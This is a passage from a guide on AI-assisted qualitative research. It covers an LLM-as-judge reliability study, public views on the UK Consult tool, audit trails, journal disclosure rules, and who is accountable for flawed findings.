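When reviewing takes this long, a team may want a second model to do it. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, using interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Five models received the full conversation and wrote one sentence about each of 712 excerpts, explaining what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, then scored all 3,560 sentences using the standard criteria of a commercial evaluation service. Trained raters scored 60 of the sentences for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three raters per sentence.

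| Model | Average human rating, out of 5 | Average rating by the judge, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.05 | 4.82 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 3.94 | 4.94 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.78 | 4.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.58 | 4.14 |
| Command R+ | 3.48 | 4.54 |

The rankings by people and by the AI judge had a correlation of 0.60, which is not statistically significant with only five models, but both put the same two models last. Han and colleagues conclude that an AI judge is suitable for eliminating weak models before people compare the rest.

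Even that modest conclusion needs more evidence. Two random rankings of five models would have the same bottom two one time in ten. Each model's human rating rests on just 12 sentences, and each model's 12 came from different excerpts. Gemini often stopped mid-sentence, which is easy to notice without a judge.

The individual disagreements between the judge and people are more revealing. When an interviewer exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot," one model described her as astonished. People gave this 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because she had not explicitly said so. When a teacher muttered something like "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay," a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this full marks, but people gave it 2.22. The judge's coherence score did not help find such cases because 59 of the 60 sentences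 received the maximum.

The criteria are partly at fault. The service defines faithfulness as staying within the given text and avoiding unsupported information, so a judge that marks down inferences is applying the definition fairly literally. A newer model with criteria written for interpretive work might do considerably better. The human ratings were also an imperfect standard, since individual ratings agreed only moderately and were acceptably reliable only when averaged.

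Still, the pattern is a serious problem for a team that wants to filter an agent's output automatically. If an agent suggested that Marta was being sarcastic about her manager, a judge like this one would probably score that lower than "her manager was supportive." The filter would then remove the reading that a researcher most needs to consider, so it is safer to use a judge only to add to what people read.

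### What the public asked of Consult

Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports what the public, rather than researchers, thinks about how much checking is enough. In May and June 2025, 144 adults broadly reflective of the UK population met in 18 small groups to assess Consult, a tool built by a British government team. Consult used GPT-4o to find themes in responses to public consultations, and officials decided which themes to use. The participants watched videos about the tool, discussed its benefits and risks, and voted.

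By the end, 60 percent of participants felt positive about the tool and 18 percent felt negative. Fewer were comfortable with the risks, at 42 percent, while 34 percent were uncomfortable. Many doubted that the tool could understand slang, sarcasm or emotional language. When asked to choose up to three of the most important safeguards, 85 percent included human oversight.

Participants also thought the share of responses that people check should depend on how important the decision is, with more checking for sensitive or local issues. They wanted experienced staff to do the checking and to keep up their skills. More than half chose clear records and AI guidelines among their safeguards. Some said that guidelines would not be enough without real consequences for breaking them.

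Consult's developers replied that human review would remain a core part of the tool, and that they were using statistical analysis to direct reviewers to the responses where review would help most. They also reported that using the model for a recent consultation had cost less than £240. At that price, nearly all the expense of a careful analysis is people's time, so any pressure to save money will be pressure to cut the review.

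The deliberation shows what people want but doesn't test whether it works. The developer had also checked the video scripts for accuracy and balance, although an outside expert reviewed them too. Consultations also differ from interview studies, because people who respond to a consultation are trying to influence a decision and can reasonably object if nobody reads what they wrote. But the principle of checking more where a mistake would do more harm applies well to interview studies too. In the home-care study, the team could read every interview with temporary workers, who have the most to lose, and a sample of the others. Nesta also states that the public's assessment would no longer hold if the tool changed so that people stopped verifying the themes. A research team could attach the same condition to its ethics approval.

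### The record a study should keep

An audit trail is a record that lets someone outside the team follow how the data became findings. For a study that uses an analysis agent, it should contain at least the following:

| Part of the record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Model | Its name and exact version, the provider, the settings, and the date of each run |
| Prompts | The full text of every instruction, including any the system wrote for itself |
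| Codebook | Every version, with its date and what changed |
| Human changes | The agent's code, the person's code and the reason for the change |
| Omissions | Interviews, passages and codes that the agent or the team dropped |
| Approvals | Who approved what, when, and what they had read before doing so |

A record of who approved the analysis can easily omit what that person read first. Approval after reading 60 transcripts means something quite different from approval after reading a table of codes.

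An agent's own log can fill thousands of lines, and saving all of it does not make it usable, as Nesta's 60 pages showed. The team should keep the log, but should also write a short decision record by hand. An entry might read:

> April 14. The agent proposed merging "sick leave at a price" into "supportive manager" because 14 passages had both codes. [Name] read all 14 in context and rejected the merge. In nine of them, the manager was kind but the worker still lost shifts. The codebook stays at version 6.

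This record takes five minutes to write and preserves the decision on which the whole finding may depend. The person who made the decision should give the reasons for it. An agent can generate a reason for any code, which may help a reviewer check the code, but that reason is not a reliable account of how the agent chose it.

The record can conflict with participants' privacy, since prompts and logs often contain parts of the interviews. Han and colleagues published their analysis scripts but withheld the interview excerpts and the models' sentences, because these could identify people. A team can do the same and let an editor or auditor inspect the withheld material under an agreement. If a participant withdraws, the team has to delete her words from the logs, which is much easier if it has planned for this.

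### What journals require

Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 qualitative researchers in mid-2024 for *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research*. Fourteen were already exploring language models for collecting or analyzing data, and participants described an urgent lack of norms. Journals now have many rules, but they differ from one journal to another.

Management journals offer a good comparison because several of them publish interpretive work. According to *Administrative Science Quarterly* (ASQ, 2026), it may make sense to have AI code text into categories that the researchers have already derived, but relying on it to interpret qualitative data inductively undermines theory building. *Our framework for responsible AI use in research and reviewing*, the policy of *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* (OBHDP), accepts AI as a coder and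 concentrates on how authors report its use. The Academy of Management's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* allows AI only for data collection, data analysis, spelling and grammar. At least one information systems journal bars generative AI from data analysis altogether.

*Organization Science*'s *Data and Methods Transparency* requires authors to disclose any use of AI. The journal also published an editorial on the subject, Murray's *Qualitative Research in the Age of AI*, on October 26, 2026. Authors planning to submit there should read both. Several operations management journals have adopted the joint *Shared Editorial Policies on AI*.

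| Policy | Where authors disclose AI use |
|---|---|
| ASQ | During submission |
| OBHDP | On a form that the journal publishes with the article, and in the manuscript if AI acted as a coder |
| AOM | In the cover letter and the acknowledgments |
| Organization Science | In the text or footnotes |
| *Shared Editorial Policies on AI* | On the submission page, in the methods section and in any acknowledgments, with the full name of the tool |

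OBHDP has the better rule for qualitative work, because a disclosure in a cover letter helps the editor but not the reader. Older reporting checklists don't make clear where to report an agent's work. Under COREQ, a 32-item checklist published in 2007 for interview and focus group studies, researchers report how many people coded the data and which software they used to manage it. An analysis agent could be reported under either item but doesn't fit either well.

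Most of these rules ask whether a team used AI and where it says so. A team could satisfy them by reporting that a researcher reviewed the output, which, given the evidence on anchoring, tells the reader very little. A more useful statement for the 60 interviews might be:

> [Model and version] coded 60 interviews on May 4, 2026, using version 7 of our codebook. Before seeing its codes, one of us coded 12 interviews by hand and read the other 48. A second researcher then coded ten of the 48, chosen at random, without seeing the agent's codes. The second researcher's codes differed from the agent's on 94 of 600 passages. After rereading these, we kept the agent's code in 31 and replaced it in 63. We developed the themes ourselves. The prompts, all codebook versions and our decision record are available on request.

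Both high and low numbers of changes are informative. If a team reviewed thousands of codes and changed none, the agent's coding may have been excellent, but readers should ask how the team checked it.

### Who answers for a wrong or harmful finding

Publishers agree that an AI system cannot be accountable for research. Cambridge University Press' *Preparing your materials* states that AI tools do not meet the accountability requirements of authorship, so papers may not list them as authors. ASQ holds authors responsible for everything they submit and expects them to independently check any analysis done with AI support.

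Holding "the authors" responsible can be too vague if five people signed the article and each assumed that another had read the transcripts. The lead investigator should answer for the decision to use an agent and for the findings as a whole. For each major step, the decision record should name one person who had the time and authority to refuse it. If a research assistant had two days to approve 6,000 codes, the person who set that deadline should answer for the result. The university shares responsibility if it encouraged the use of agents to save money and did not pay for people to check their work. The company that supplies the model may be liable under its contract for a data leak, but it did not choose the research question or decide to publish.

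An accurate finding can still do harm. Suppose the report quotes Marta, a worker whose manager was "very good about it" before she lost both weekend shifts, and her manager recognizes the story. The agent may have picked the quotation and software may have confirmed it was genuine, but a person approved it for publication and should have asked who might recognize it. The lead investigator must then contact Marta, ask what she wants, remove the quotation where still possible, and report the incident to the ethics committee.

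If a finding is wrong, the team owes a correction to the people who relied on it as well as to the journal. An agency may already have changed its schedules after reading that temporary workers lose fewer shifts. The team can use the decision record to find which version of the codebook produced the mistake and which other findings depend on the same code.
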